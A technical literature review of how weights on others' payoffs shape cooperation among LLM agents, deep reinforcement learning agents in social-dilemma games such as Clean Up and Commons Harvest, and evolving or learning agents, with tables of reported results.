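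In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) expressed the weight r that an agent puts on its partner's outcome as an angle whose tangent is roughly r, so 0° is selfish and 45° is equal concern. Eight models received profiles from human participants and played a centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop or pass. The pot starts at 40 and grows by 40 each turn, and whoever stops gets 75% of it. If an agent expects its partner to stop next, passing is worthwhile on the first turn if r is above 0.2, but on the fifth only if r is above 0.69. Agents with a fixed weight should therefore stop less often at higher angles and more often as the game goes on.

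The models mostly followed both patterns. On the last turn of one version, where passing left both players with nothing, more prosocial profiles made the models slightly more likely to stop, as would be expected from the weight. However, Saponara and colleagues compared the models with people and did not calculate what each weight implied. In this same version, only two of the eight models matched human play better than an agent that chose at random. GPT-5.4 Mini came closest to human play in the other version, although it passed a test of the game's rules less than 23% of the time.

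Instructions may also fail to replace a model's existing tendencies. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) assigned angles from −15° to 60° to players in Port of Mars, a game about maintaining a shared habitat. Players with low angles competed for points, but the paper suggests the models may have had a prosocial tendency that the prompts could not fully override.

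Fine-tuning can build a preference into the model itself. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained versions of GPT-4o on the best strategies of a selfish agent and of homo moralis, an agent that gives weight to what would happen if everyone acted as it does. The original model cooperated too much and responded little to incentives. The trained versions acted more consistently with their intended preferences in the games used for training.

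The preference did not carry over as predicted to a new game in which two firms repeatedly set prices. When the prompt emphasised competition, the selfish version charged the equilibrium price, while the moral version charged considerably less. A homo moralis that counts only the two firms' profits should charge more than the equilibrium price, because both firms would gain if both raised their prices. The moral version may have learned a broader idea of fairness that includes customers.

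Other results cast doubt on whether a single fixed weight on others' payoffs can describe these agents. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) models their play as a weighted sum of their own and others' payoffs, minus a penalty for acting differently from the others, and lets the weight change from round to round. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) multiplied every payoff in a game by the same number. This leaves all equilibria unchanged at any fixed weight, but five commercial models changed how often they cooperated. That change rules out exact maximisation of a weighted sum, but not a fixed weight combined with random errors, because agents that make fewer mistakes when more is at stake would also change their behaviour.

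Spelling out the objective can help agents cooperate when others expect it. In *Exploit or conform?* (2026), models learned what share of a community expected cooperation. When the prompt listed the parts of their utility (material payoff, consistency with their own beliefs and conformity), they cooperated more as that share rose, broadly as a simple formula predicted. Without the list, they cooperated less as the share rose.

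## How much weight on others deep reinforcement learning agents need

To estimate the self-interest level of Markov games, Willis and colleagues trained agents with different values of s, the share of its own reward that each agent keeps. They looked for the largest s at which the group still learns to cooperate.

### Lowering the share step by step

Willis and colleagues wanted to find a share s at which agents would cooperate whatever policies they started with, so they chose a difficult starting point. One selfish agent first learned the game alone, and other selfish agents then joined until the game was full. The researchers then lowered s in nine steps, training the agents from their existing policies for another 9,000 episodes (18 million time steps) at each step. If agents that have learned to be selfish switch to cooperation at some value of s, selfish behaviour is probably no longer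 an equilibrium at that value.

The agents learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how far a policy can change in one update. Each agent had its own neural network, so the agents could take on different roles. Willis and colleagues repeated the procedure with five random seeds. The nine shares correspond to weights r of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.33, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.75 and 1.

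Willis and colleagues judged cooperation by the group's total reward. They found the share with the highest average total, then used Dunnett's test, which compares several groups with one reference group, to find which shares had significantly lower totals, with a p-value threshold of 0.1. The estimated self-interest level is the largest share whose total was not significantly lower.

In Commons Harvest, groups of up to four selfish agents kept the apple patches alive. Groups of five to seven quickly ate all the apples, and none regrew. An agent that picks the last apple in a patch gets the whole benefit but bears only part of the future loss, and its share of that loss shrinks as the group grows.

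In Clean Up, seven agents also pick apples worth 1 each, but apples grow only if the agents keep a river clean. Cleaning earns nothing, and apples stop growing once pollution reaches 40%. The table gives the average total reward around the estimated levels, with standard deviations across seeds in brackets.

| Weight r | Share s | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 295 (171) | 3,646 (416) |
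| 0.4 | 0.29 | 540 (45) | 4,173 (374) |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 510 (48) | 4,613 (439) |
| 0.6 | 0.22 | 524 (30) | 4,289 (674) |

Commons Harvest therefore needs a weight between 0.33 and 0.4, and Clean Up needs one between 0.4 and 0.5. The difference between the games is uncertain because r = 0.4 failed the test in Clean Up with a p-value of 0.06, and with the more usual threshold of 0.05 both games would have the same level. Each lower share also came with more training, so some of the improvement could come from the extra episodes.

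Agents that cooperated in Clean Up divided the work unequally. In a recording of selfish agents, three cleaned the river at the start of the episode, left when apples appeared and returned only after the apples had run out. After training with reward exchange, one of the three cleaned full time and picked no apples. If the agents actually transfer rewards, then at s = 0.25 a cleaner that picks nothing receives 86% as much as each of six equally successful harvesters, but if the weight is only a term in the training objective, the cleaner's material payoff is zero.

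### Where the agents start

Willis and colleagues then trained new groups whose members had previously played only alone. These agents cooperated at shares slightly above the estimated self-interest level, but took longer to do so. The weight an agent needs depends on what it has already learned, as it does for gradient learners in Game B. An agent that has harvested alone has learned to spare the patches, because any harvest lost by exhausting them was its own, whereas agents trained in a selfish group have to unlearn overharvesting.

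These runs are also the best evidence that the weight changes the equilibria as well as the ease of learning. The agents all began with the same experience, but they failed to cooperate at s = 1 and cooperated at the estimated level without any gradual lowering of s. To check the incentives, Willis and colleagues mixed fixed cooperative and selfish policies in every proportion and ran 225 episodes with each mixture. In Commons Harvest, switching to the selfish policy raised an agent's own reward however many others cooperated, while each additional cooperator raised the total reward. Cooperation was therefore not an equilibrium for selfish agents choosing between these two policies.

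A more direct test would be to freeze six of the trained cooperators and retrain the seventh. If the seventh could not raise its weighted reward, that would be evidence that the group had reached an equilibrium, though the learning algorithm might have missed a better policy.

### When caring fully makes learning harder

The average total was highest at r = 0.4 in Commons Harvest and r = 0.5 in Clean Up, and these weights also did best when agents started from single-player policies. In the main test, the totals at larger weights were not statistically significantly different, so the data support only the claim that more concern for others brought no further gain. In theory, r = 1 should allow an outcome at least as good as any smaller weight does, because all agents then maximise the same total and the joint policy with the highest total is always an equilibrium.

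In Commons Harvest, seven agents with a team reward clearly missed the best outcome. One agent playing alone had collected more apples than the seven did together, so they would have earned more if six had stood in an empty corner and let the seventh harvest.

Willis and colleagues suggest that a team reward makes it harder for agents to tell which of their actions caused a reward, a problem known as credit assignment. It can also produce idle agents, which are rewarded for others' work and so learn little about how to contribute. As a rough illustration, suppose seven agents' apple incomes vary independently, each with variance v. The variance of one agent's weighted reward is (1 + 6r²)v, which is 2.5v at r = 0.5 and 7v at r = 1. The standard deviation rises by about two thirds between these values, while the reward for picking an apple stays the same. The agent therefore needs more experience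 to learn that picking apples increases its reward.

### Cooperation that selfish agents miss

Externality Mushrooms, the third game, turned out not to be a social dilemma. Five agents eat mushrooms of several colours. A red mushroom gives a reward of 1 to the agent that eats it. A green one gives 2, split among all five agents, and a blue one gives 3, split among the other four. Orange mushrooms destroy red ones. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow.

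Selfish agents that trained together from the start ate almost nothing but red mushrooms and earned little. Those that started alone and were gradually joined by others ate more green ones and earned more. When Willis and colleagues mixed the two kinds of policy, agents generally earned more for themselves with the cooperative one. An agent that eats a green mushroom immediately gets only 0.4, but it later receives a share of the reward when others eat the new green mushrooms. PPO failed to credit the original action with this delayed reward. An agent alone gets the full 2 for a green mushroom, so it learns to eat them before other agents dilute the reward.

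Reward exchange slightly lowered the total for agents that had already learned this. But if agents trained together from the start, a weight could appear to solve a dilemma. In immediate rewards, a red mushroom is worth 1 to an agent with weight r, a green one 0.4 + 1.6r and a blue one 3r. Short-sighted agents would therefore switch from red to blue once r passed ⅓. An experimenter who saw the total rise might wrongly conclude that selfish agents had no reason to cooperate, when they had one but had not learned it.

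### Inequity aversion and social value orientation

Researchers gave learning agents social preferences before they measured self-interest levels. Hughes and colleagues added inequity aversion to agents in Markov games in 2018, and McKee and colleagues did the same with social value orientation in 2020. Both preferences use a running average of recent rewards, because agents in these games rarely receive rewards at the same time.

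*Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of inequity aversion in which an agent loses α times the average amount by which others are ahead of it, and β times the average amount by which it is ahead of them. With two agents and β below 1, this is equivalent to the agent that is ahead giving the other's reward a weight of β/(1 − β), and the agent that is behind giving it a weight of −α/(1 + α). At α = β = 0.5, these weights are 1 and −⅓. An inequity-averse agent can therefore be generous when it is ahead and spiteful when it is behind.

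Social value orientation sets a target for the ratio between others' average reward and an agent's own. The target is an angle whose tangent is that ratio, and the agent loses reward in proportion to its distance from the target. At 45°, the target is equality, which a group can reach with everyone poor. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, found that raising the angle from 0° to 45° increased the return in Clean Up only from about 0 to 51, while 90° gave 1,411. In an open version of Commons Harvest, agents did slightly worse at 45° than at 0°, with 68 against 80, but reached 255 at 90°. (Guo and colleagues tuned the strength of the penalty at 90°, which may favour that angle.)

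### Nine games at five weights

SocialJax is a set of nine social dilemmas that run fast enough on graphics processors to make many training runs practical. Guo and colleagues trained PPO agents with reward exchange at five weights and picked the smallest weight that gave at least 95% of the best return. The table gives average returns for six of the games.

| Game | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1 | Smallest sufficient r |
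|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 | 0.25 |
| Coins | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 | 0.5 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 | 0.5 |
| Mushrooms | 232 | 342 | 415 | 410 | 398 | 0.5 |
| Commons Harvest (open) | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 | 1 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 | 1 |

In the standard rules of Coins, each of the two agents earns 1 for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Taking the other agent's coin therefore stops being worthwhile at r = ½, or at r = ⅓ if the other agent would otherwise have picked it up. The returns are roughly consistent with incentives changing in that range, rising from 93 at r = 0.25 to almost the maximum at r = 0.5.

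In Clean Up, agents at r = 0.5 earned nearly twice as much as agents with a common reward. They cleaned about as many river tiles (107 against 110), so a lack of cleaning cannot explain the gap. Agents with a common reward were probably worse at harvesting, which fits the credit assignment explanation. If the return under a common reward were the benchmark, r = 0.25 would count as full cooperation, even though its return is well below the best.

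For open Commons Harvest, the 95% rule gives r = 1, but the sharpest change comes between 0.25 and 0.5, a range that contains the estimate from Willis and colleagues. The returns at 0.75 and 1 differ by only 27, with standard deviations of 21 and 35, so a rule based on a statistical test might well have given 0.75 instead.

Guo and colleagues attribute the high weight in Gift Refinement, where tokens become more valuable when agents give them to others, to strong incentives to free-ride. Yet when they mixed fixed policies, they found that an agent earned more by cooperating if everyone else cooperated. This makes the game resemble a stag hunt, where the difficulty is reaching cooperation rather than keeping it. They found the same pattern in Mushrooms and open Commons Harvest, but not in Clean Up, where an agent gains by defecting once enough others cooperate. The Commons Harvest result conflicts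 with that of Willis and colleagues, who found that an agent always earns more with the selfish policy. However, the two studies used different maps and trained policies, and each result applies only to the policies compared.

### Preferences for fair outcomes

A sum of rewards takes no account of who receives them. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, replaced each agent's expected return V with its logarithm, so agent i maximises

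log V_i + r × (sum of log V_j over the others).

A small change in agent j's return then matters rV_i/V_j times as much to agent i as the same change in its own return. At r = 0.7, an agent earning three times as much as another gives the poorer agent's return an effective weight of 2.1, while the poorer agent gives the richer one's return a weight of 0.23.

Xu and colleagues calculated the weight r at which mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium in a matrix game, but did not analyse when mutual defection stops being one. In the prisoner's dilemma (4, 3, 2, 1), both thresholds are ½ with ordinary payoffs. If the payoffs are replaced by their logarithms, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium at r = 0.26, while mutual defection remains one until r = 1. The logarithms turn additive payoffs into complements, so cooperating is more attractive when the other agent cooperates too. This makes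 cooperation easier to sustain, but a group that starts out defecting may find it harder to reach.

In Clean Up, seven agents with separate networks and r = 1 collected about 120 apples per episode with the logarithmic objective and 40 with the ordinary sum. With the sum, only two agents learned to harvest, while the others cleaned or did nothing. The Gini coefficient was near 0.8 in that case, where 0 means everyone receives the same and a value close to 1 means one agent in a large group receives everything. With the logarithmic objective, all seven agents collected similar amounts.

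Agents with the summed objective evidently collected fewer apples because they failed to learn a better policy, not because their objective favored a smaller harvest. That objective ranks joint policies by total discounted reward, so 120 apples spread over a short episode would normally beat 40. Training was also short, at 300,000 time steps with 100 steps per episode. With the logarithmic objective, agents collected the most apples when r was 0.7 and the fewest when it was 1, which again suggests that some self-interest helps learning. Xu and colleagues had no proof that their algorithm converges to an equilibrium, and they noted that apples regrew too fast for seven agents to create real scarcity.

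Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined altruism with a preference for equality in another way. (The paper carries the date of a 2022 conference but appeared online in July 2026.) In their version of Clean Up, each of two agents maximises

(0.3R₁^ρ + 0.7R₂^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where R₁ is its own future return, R₂ is the other's and ρ = 0.2. When the returns are equal, the implied weight on the other agent is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. It rises when the agent is ahead and falls when it is behind. This is far more concern for a single partner than in the seven-agent games, although seven agents with r = 0.5 also give the other six a combined weight of 3.

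Wei and colleagues made cleaning fail half the time and ran ten seeds with each type of agent. With the combined preference, both agents became regular cleaners in nine runs. This happened in two runs with inequity aversion, and never with selfish agents or agents that maximised the shared total. In the shared-total runs, one agent cleaned and the other harvested. These agents spent about as much effort on cleaning as those with the combined preference, but earned 0.18 per time step, compared with 0.31.

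The agents that never learned to share the cleaning would therefore have scored higher on their own objective if they had shared it. They may have reached an equilibrium in which neither could gain by changing its role alone, or they may not have finished learning. With ordinary cleaning, agents with the combined preference both cleaned in six of the ten runs. In Commons Harvest, these agents earned 0.72 per time step and agents with a shared total earned 0.58, but that comparison used a single seed.

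### Agents with unequal rewards

A preference for equal rewards can fail when agents cannot earn the same. Demir and colleagues tested this in Coins with a high-reward agent, which earns 1.5 per coin, and a low-reward agent, which earns 0.5. The high-reward agent loses 3 when the other agent takes its coin, while the low-reward agent loses only 1.

The two agents therefore need very different weights before they leave each other's coins alone. The low-reward agent should do so once r exceeds 1/6. The high-reward agent gains 1.5 from taking a coin while its partner loses 1, so it needs r above 1.5, or above 1 if the owner would otherwise have picked up the coin. No shared weight below 1 makes both hold back. Full restraint also does not clearly raise the total reward, so the standard of collecting only one's own coins is partly about fairness.

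Demir and colleagues corrected inequity aversion and social value orientation by measuring each agent's recent reward against its own highest and lowest values. They also let some agents have stronger social preferences than others, and had agents learn about others' rewards only from those they could see. The agents learned with a neural-network version of Q-learning.

In Coins, independent selfish agents took coins of both colours, and their average return ended near zero. Ordinary inequity aversion helped somewhat, but the high-reward agent in particular failed to cooperate fully. With the corrections, both agents learned to take only their own coins.

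The side effects were worse in a version of Commons Harvest with five high-reward and five low-reward agents, where a beam removes its target from play for 25 steps. Under ordinary inequity aversion, the low-reward agents stopped moving and left the remaining apples to the high-reward agents. Under ordinary social value orientation, the low-reward agents aimed their beams at the high-reward agents, which narrowed the reward gap but produced no apples. Both behaviors followed from the incentives the agents had been given. The corrected versions eliminated both behaviors and reduced conflict, which suggests that the change in incentives mattered, although the main comparisons changed several features at once.

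### Estimating what others receive

All of these preferences require some information about other agents' rewards. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, withheld those rewards but let agents see what others observed and did during training. Each agent learned to predict its own reward and applied that predictor to the others' experiences to estimate what it would have earned in their place. They tuned every method on three seeds, then retrained it on eight new ones. Their social terms use running totals of reward, so the settings do not convert directly to r.

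In Escape Room, one of their games, a weight on others that keeps cooperation going may not be enough to start it. Three of five agents must pull a lever at the same time, losing 1 each, so that the other two can leave and earn 10 each. A puller that stops gains 1 but makes the others lose 20, so r = 0.05 is enough to keep it pulling. But an agent that pulls alone can't open the door, so no weight gives it an immediate reason to start. Selfish agents never learned to open the door. Agents that valued others' true rewards reached the best total of 17, as did inequity-averse agents that used estimates and also predicted others' future rewards. However, the same individuals pulled the lever in every episode. When agents kept a record of past gains, they spread the losses more widely, but total reward fell to about a quarter of the maximum.

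In Clean Up with five agents, who gained depended heavily on the preference. "Benevolent" agents here value others' average reward.

| Agents in Clean Up | Total apples | Poorest agent's apples |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 248 | 5 |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 1,530 | 0 |
| Benevolent, estimates used in the policy update | 1,286 | 83 |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 964 | 96 |
| Inequity-averse, estimates and predicted future rewards | 1,353 | 252 |

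When benevolent agents saw the true rewards, the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning and the richest ate a third of the apples. Inequity-averse agents that estimated rewards and predicted future ones divided both the apples and the cleaning almost equally, but their total was about 12% lower. They did better than inequity-averse agents that saw the true rewards, but only the agents with estimates also predicted future rewards, so the comparison does not show that seeing less is better. Predictions help because an agent that has just cleaned the river looks poor by its past rewards, even though apples will soon grow for it.

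True rewards helped more in Commons Harvest with seven agents. Selfish agents collected 211 in total, benevolent agents with true rewards collected 657, and benevolent agents with estimates collected 416. But almost all the extra apples went to one agent, and the poorest received less than 1, whereas the poorest selfish agent received 28. Inequity-averse agents with true rewards ended at −1,935. In this version, being hit by a beam reduces an agent's reward by 50 and firing one reduces it by 1, so agents that disliked being behind had a reason to shoot others.

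Some of these results cannot describe a change of equilibrium. In the table's third row, Mohamed and colleagues left the agents' rewards unchanged and used the estimates only to decide which actions to reinforce. They point out that this rule does not follow the gradient of any fixed social objective, so the agents' behavior cannot be described as an equilibrium of a weighted game. Learning was also fragile in a way that payoffs don't explain. When agents could see only a 15 × 15 area, the predictions of future reward that had helped inequity-averse agents made them stop cooperating. Adding the same predictions to agents with true rewards also made them stop cooperating.

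## Whether evolution favours the same weights when agents learn

The evolutionary models described so far leave out learning. They assume that agents reach an equilibrium of the game their weights create, that they reach it before selection acts on their material payoffs, and that each agent adjusts to its partner's weight. Learning agents can violate all three assumptions.

### Where learners settle

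In *Learning leads to bounded rationality and the evolution of cognitive bias*, Leimar and McNamara (2019) simulated groups whose members repeatedly invested in a public good. Each member knew only its own reward from each round, and gradually shifted its investment towards amounts that gave higher rewards than it expected. The investments approached the Nash equilibrium of a single round, so the equilibrium assumption held.

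Leimar and McNamara then let selection change the cost that members perceive, while the true cost stayed the same. Members evolved to overestimate the cost. An agent with this bias invests less, so its partners learn to invest more, which leaves it better off. The bias was largest in pairs, where the paper's parameters imply that a partner offsets a third of any cut in the other's investment, and it shrank towards zero in large groups. The bias works in the same direction as the spite that evolves when efforts are substitutes, although it is not a weight on others.

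Agents in this model cannot see each other's biases. A partner only has to learn how to respond to what the agent does. If the same agents stay together for long enough, learning can therefore replace the visible weights that the evolutionary models require. Agents might also adjust by inferring what a partner wants. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) found that this ability gives cooperation an advantage in an evolutionary model.

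Other learning rules can settle at outcomes that are not equilibria. *Learning to Cooperate* (Dridi and Akçay, 2018) studies pairs of agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by c and raises its partner's by b. Each agent inherits a reward for each of the four outcomes. After every round, it adds the reward to a running score for the action it took, and it chooses actions with higher scores more often. Any action that brings a positive reward becomes more likely, even if the other action would have brought more. Two agents rewarded with their own material payoffs can therefore learn to cooperate, although each would get b instead of b − c by defecting.

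Adding a positive weight r changes the reward for cooperating with a defector to rb − c. If r is below c/b, no reward changes sign, so the same pure outcomes remain stable as for selfish agents. Above c/b, this reward is positive, so the agent can keep cooperating with a partner that always defects.

When Dridi and Akçay let the four rewards evolve, the successful combinations tended to make mutual cooperation rewarding and being exploited punishing. Purely other-regarding rewards, which are positive only when the agent itself cooperates, evolved only under special conditions. Rewards that always lead to defection also did well, and the simulated populations had them 15–20% of the time.

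### A rule that combines fairness and efficiency

Repeated games usually have many equilibria, so agents' learning rules can determine which one they reach. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) compares selfish learning with a rule called fairness-mediated team learning (FMTL).

Each agent's strategy consists of a probability of cooperating in the first round and four more probabilities, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. To learn, an agent considers changing one of these probabilities by up to 0.1. A selfish learner keeps the change if it raises the agent's own long-run payoff. An FMTL learner judges the change by one of two standards. With probability

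ω = exp(−d²/2σ²),

it keeps the change if the pair's total payoff rises. Otherwise, it keeps the change if the difference between the two payoffs, d, shrinks. The number σ sets how much inequality the learner tolerates. At σ = 0.1, the learner uses the total 61% of the time when the payoffs differ by 0.1, but only 1% of the time when they differ by 0.3.

No fixed weight r describes this rule. When payoffs are equal, the learner maximises the total, which corresponds to r = 1. When it is far behind its partner, it maximises its own payoff minus its partner's, which corresponds to r = −1. When it is far ahead, it will lower its own payoff to reduce the gap.

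Suppose an FMTL learner and a selfish learner both start by always defecting. Their payoffs are equal, so the FMTL learner tries cooperating more often, which raises their total payoff. This puts its partner ahead, so the FMTL learner changes its strategy to narrow the gap. It can end up cooperating mainly after its partner cooperates. Once it rewards cooperation strongly enough, the selfish partner earns more by cooperating too.

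The table shows how often simulated pairs ended with a roughly efficient outcome, meaning one with close to the highest total payoff. In some games, agents achieve this by taking turns cooperating. In the hero game, both agents gain if exactly one of them departs from mutual cooperation.

| Game (T, R, P, S) | Two selfish learners | FMTL and selfish learner |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (2, 1, 0, −1) | 6% | over 99% |
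| Prisoner's dilemma, taking turns is best (9, 3, 0, −1) | 5% | over 99% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, taking turns is worst (5, 4, 3, 0) | 3% | 20% |
| Stag hunt (4, 5, 2, 1) | 63% | 90% |
| Stag hunt (3, 4, 2, 0) | 38% | 60% |
| Snowdrift (4, 3, −1, 0) | 25% | 98% |
| Snowdrift, taking turns is best (9, 3, −1, 0) | over 99% | over 99% |
| Hero (2, 1, 0, 3) | over 99% | over 99% |

When one agent was an FMTL learner, the two agents also received roughly equal payoffs in over 99% of runs in every game. Two selfish learners did so in only 22–32% of runs in the snowdrift and hero games.

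FMTL needs both of its standards, total payoff and fairness. In the first prisoner's dilemma, a learner that used only the total payoff usually cooperated whatever its partner did, and the selfish partner exploited it. A learner that used only fairness got equal but often low payoffs. Replacing the total payoff with the agent's own payoff worked about as badly as selfish learning.

In all the games McAvoy and colleagues studied, the payoffs that two FMTL learners reach are also possible at an equilibrium between selfish agents. FMTL therefore helps agents find a better equilibrium that selfish agents could also sustain, whereas a fixed weight in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma can make cooperation an equilibrium when it was not one before.

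The comparison somewhat favours FMTL, because McAvoy and colleagues chose σ for each game, usually to maximise the FMTL learner's payoff against a selfish one. They report qualitatively similar results with σ = 0.25 in all the main examples. Both kinds of learner could also reliably determine whether a change in strategy would help, without estimating this from noisy rewards.

The 6% cooperation rate also does not apply to selfish learners in general. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, found that cooperation among reward-driven learners with the same one-round memory depends on how much they care about future rewards, how often they explore and how fast they learn. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can lead self-interested agents to cooperate if they value the future over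 short-term temptation.

### How long agents learn before selection acts

FMTL's advantage takes time to appear because the learner must first accept losses while its partner is still defecting. To study this delay, McAvoy and colleagues treated the two learning rules as competing types in a large population. Selection depended on the types' average payoffs after each pair had n chances to revise its strategies.

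In the first prisoner's dilemma, selfish learning takes over from any starting mix when n is below about 20. For somewhat larger n, either rule can take over if enough agents use it at first. When n is above about 60, FMTL spreads even if only one agent in a thousand uses it at first.

FMTL spreads even though a selfish learner never earns less than its FMTL partner. When FMTL is rare, selfish learners mostly meet each other, usually learn to defect and earn close to 0. An FMTL learner paired with a selfish learner eventually earns close to 1. The selfish partner earns at least as much, but few selfish learners are paired with an FMTL learner.

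With enough time, FMTL also takes over in the other prisoner's dilemmas, both stag hunts and the first snowdrift game. In the remaining snowdrift game and the hero game, selfish pairs already get close to the highest total. FMTL makes payoffs more equal, but selection in this model depends only on the average payoff, so neither rule has much of an advantage in the long run. Over shorter periods, selfish learning does better because it settles sooner.

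Dridi and Akçay found that the number of rounds had a similar effect. Their results were much the same whether pairs played 150 rounds or 50. With only 10 rounds, selfish rewards were the most common at every ratio of benefit to cost, because agents with conditionally cooperative rewards did not have time to learn to defect against selfish partners.

A fixed weight can also reduce its holder's earnings before it increases them. In Bester and Güth's game with k = 0.5, an agent with a weight of ⅓ earns slightly less than a selfish agent until its partner adjusts, and slightly more afterwards. If the partner adjusts all at once, the weight increases the agent's total earnings only if this happens within the first 37% of their time together. A partner that learns slowly can therefore make a weight disadvantageous, even if the partner eventually reaches the predicted equilibrium.

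Selection may also change how agents learn. *Evolution of noisy learning in games* (2025) lets selection act on how reliably agents switch to better strategies and finds that noisy learning can be a strategic advantage. A model in which only the weights evolve leaves out selection on learning.

### Partners that ignore the weight

A visible weight helps its holder only if partners respond to it. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, by Anthony DiGiovanni, Nicolas Macé and Jesse Clifton, examines what happens if some agents do not respond. It extends Bester and Güth's game by adding agents that always take one fixed action. The other agents, which the paper calls rational, have a weight on their partner's payoff. Rational agents play the equilibrium with each other and the best response to a fixed action. All agents know each other's weights or fixed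 actions.

Without complexity costs, the stable weight k/(2 − k) still resists invasion, but selection does not remove a newcomer that always takes the action residents take with each other. Residents with this weight reach the best point on their partners' response line, so a fixed action can match their payoff but not beat it.

A population that always takes the selfish equilibrium action is also stable in this weaker sense. In the lake with k = −0.5, a spiteful newcomer does worse than the residents, just as it would with a hidden weight, because its partners keep their effort at 4 whatever it does. Rational selfish agents can enter and do as well as the residents, because they also choose an effort of 4.

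Working out a response to each partner takes more computation than repeating one action, so DiGiovanni and colleagues subtracted a small penalty, ε_R, from the payoff of rational agents. Any positive penalty breaks the tie, and they proved that the only evolutionarily stable strategy is then to always take the selfish equilibrium action. This means no weight on others survives if agents play a single game.

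A fixed-action agent that plays several games may need several actions. DiGiovanni and colleagues penalised such an agent by ε_P for each different action it used. A rational agent's penalty was a single ε_P, for the one weight it used in every game, plus ε_R. They then simulated populations of ten agents playing two versions of Bester and Güth's game. In most rounds, each agent switched to the best strategy against a randomly chosen member of the population.

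When ε_P was large enough, weights on others became stable again. When k was close to zero in one game, the evolved weight was positive if k in the other game was well above zero and negative if it was well below zero. If k in the other game was between −0.1 and 0.1, agents evolved to be almost selfish or to use a single fixed action.

Each agent uses the same weight in both games, so the result depends on how strongly selection acts in each. When agents spent equal time in games with k = 0.5 and k = −0.5, they evolved to be somewhat altruistic. Setting the average slope of the payoff to zero gives a weight of about 0.15. Selection is stronger in the game with complements because agents work harder in it and have more to gain.

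Strong interactions can also affect the evolved weight more than frequent ones, because selection on the weight grows roughly with the square of k. If agents spend only a tenth of their time in a game with k = −0.75 and the rest in one with k = 0.05, the same calculation gives a weight of −0.26, almost the −0.27 that would evolve if they played only the first game. In the simulations, too, the weight changed little once the strongly negative game made up about a tenth of play.

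These results depend on the chosen costs. DiGiovanni and colleagues raised ε_P until populations almost always evolved a weight. They tested five mixes of the games with k = 0.5 and k = −0.5, with the second game making up between 10% and 90% of play. A cost of 0.0015 was enough in all five, and a smaller cost was enough when either game made up 90%. When one game was almost never played, agents evolved to use a single fixed action even at a cost of 0.002. A cost of 0.0015 is about 0.5% of what selfish agents earn on average across the two games, but 150 times the cost that DiGiovanni and colleagues assigned to rationality. They acknowledge that this ratio may look unrealistic, but argue that learning a separate rule for every situation could cost much more than developing one general decision procedure.

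Complexity penalties also weaken the secret handshake argument, in which newcomers copy residents but cooperate with each other. If this flexible strategy carries a larger penalty than the others, it can't invade a population that always takes the selfish equilibrium action. DiGiovanni and colleagues expect the same result for populations that play several games, but have not shown it.

The model suggests that, in machine learning, selection is more likely to favour a general objective when agents face many different tasks. But the model's agents compute best responses rather than learn them. A trained network may need about the same amount of compute to run whether it has learned one fixed action or a response to every partner, so the assumed difference in computation may not apply.

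### Evolving the rewards of deep learning agents

In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) used selection to shape the rewards of deep reinforcement learning agents. Groups of five, drawn from a population of 50, played Clean Up and a version of Commons Harvest. Each agent trained on its own reward plus the output of a small neural network that took in all the players' recent or expected rewards. Selection and mutation changed these networks while the agents learned their policies.

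Wang and colleagues compared three arrangements:

| Reward networks | How agents formed groups | What selection rewarded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per agent | At random | The agent's own return | No improvement in Clean Up, moderate improvement in Commons Harvest |
| One per agent | With similarly cooperative agents | The agent's own return | High group return in both games |
| One for the whole group | At random | The group's total return | High group return in both games |

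When groups were formed at random, individual reward networks tended to evolve to be selfish. In Clean Up, the total reward stayed near zero, as it did for agents without reward networks. This agrees with the theory for hidden weights, since groups changed after every episode and partners had little chance to learn how to respond to a particular agent.

For assortative matching, Wang and colleagues ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been and grouped those with similar ranks. In Clean Up, they ranked agents by how often each had cleaned the river. This matching made no difference to agents without reward networks, so it helped only when selection could also change what agents found rewarding.

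In the shared arrangement, selection scored each policy by its own agent's return but scored the reward network by the whole group's return. These agents did as well as those with assortative matching and those with the inequity aversion that Hughes and colleagues had designed by hand. Since every partner has the same reward network, this is like the network playing only with clones, and theory predicts concern for the group in that case. The result doesn't show that an agent would gain from caring about partners that don't care about it.

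The evolved rewards also differed between games. In Clean Up, one of the network's two hidden units had almost no effect, and Wang and colleagues concluded that agents only needed to find others' rewards rewarding. In Commons Harvest, both units had large effects with opposite signs, perhaps because agents also had to discourage overharvesting. A single weight r might describe the evolved preference in Clean Up but not in Commons Harvest.

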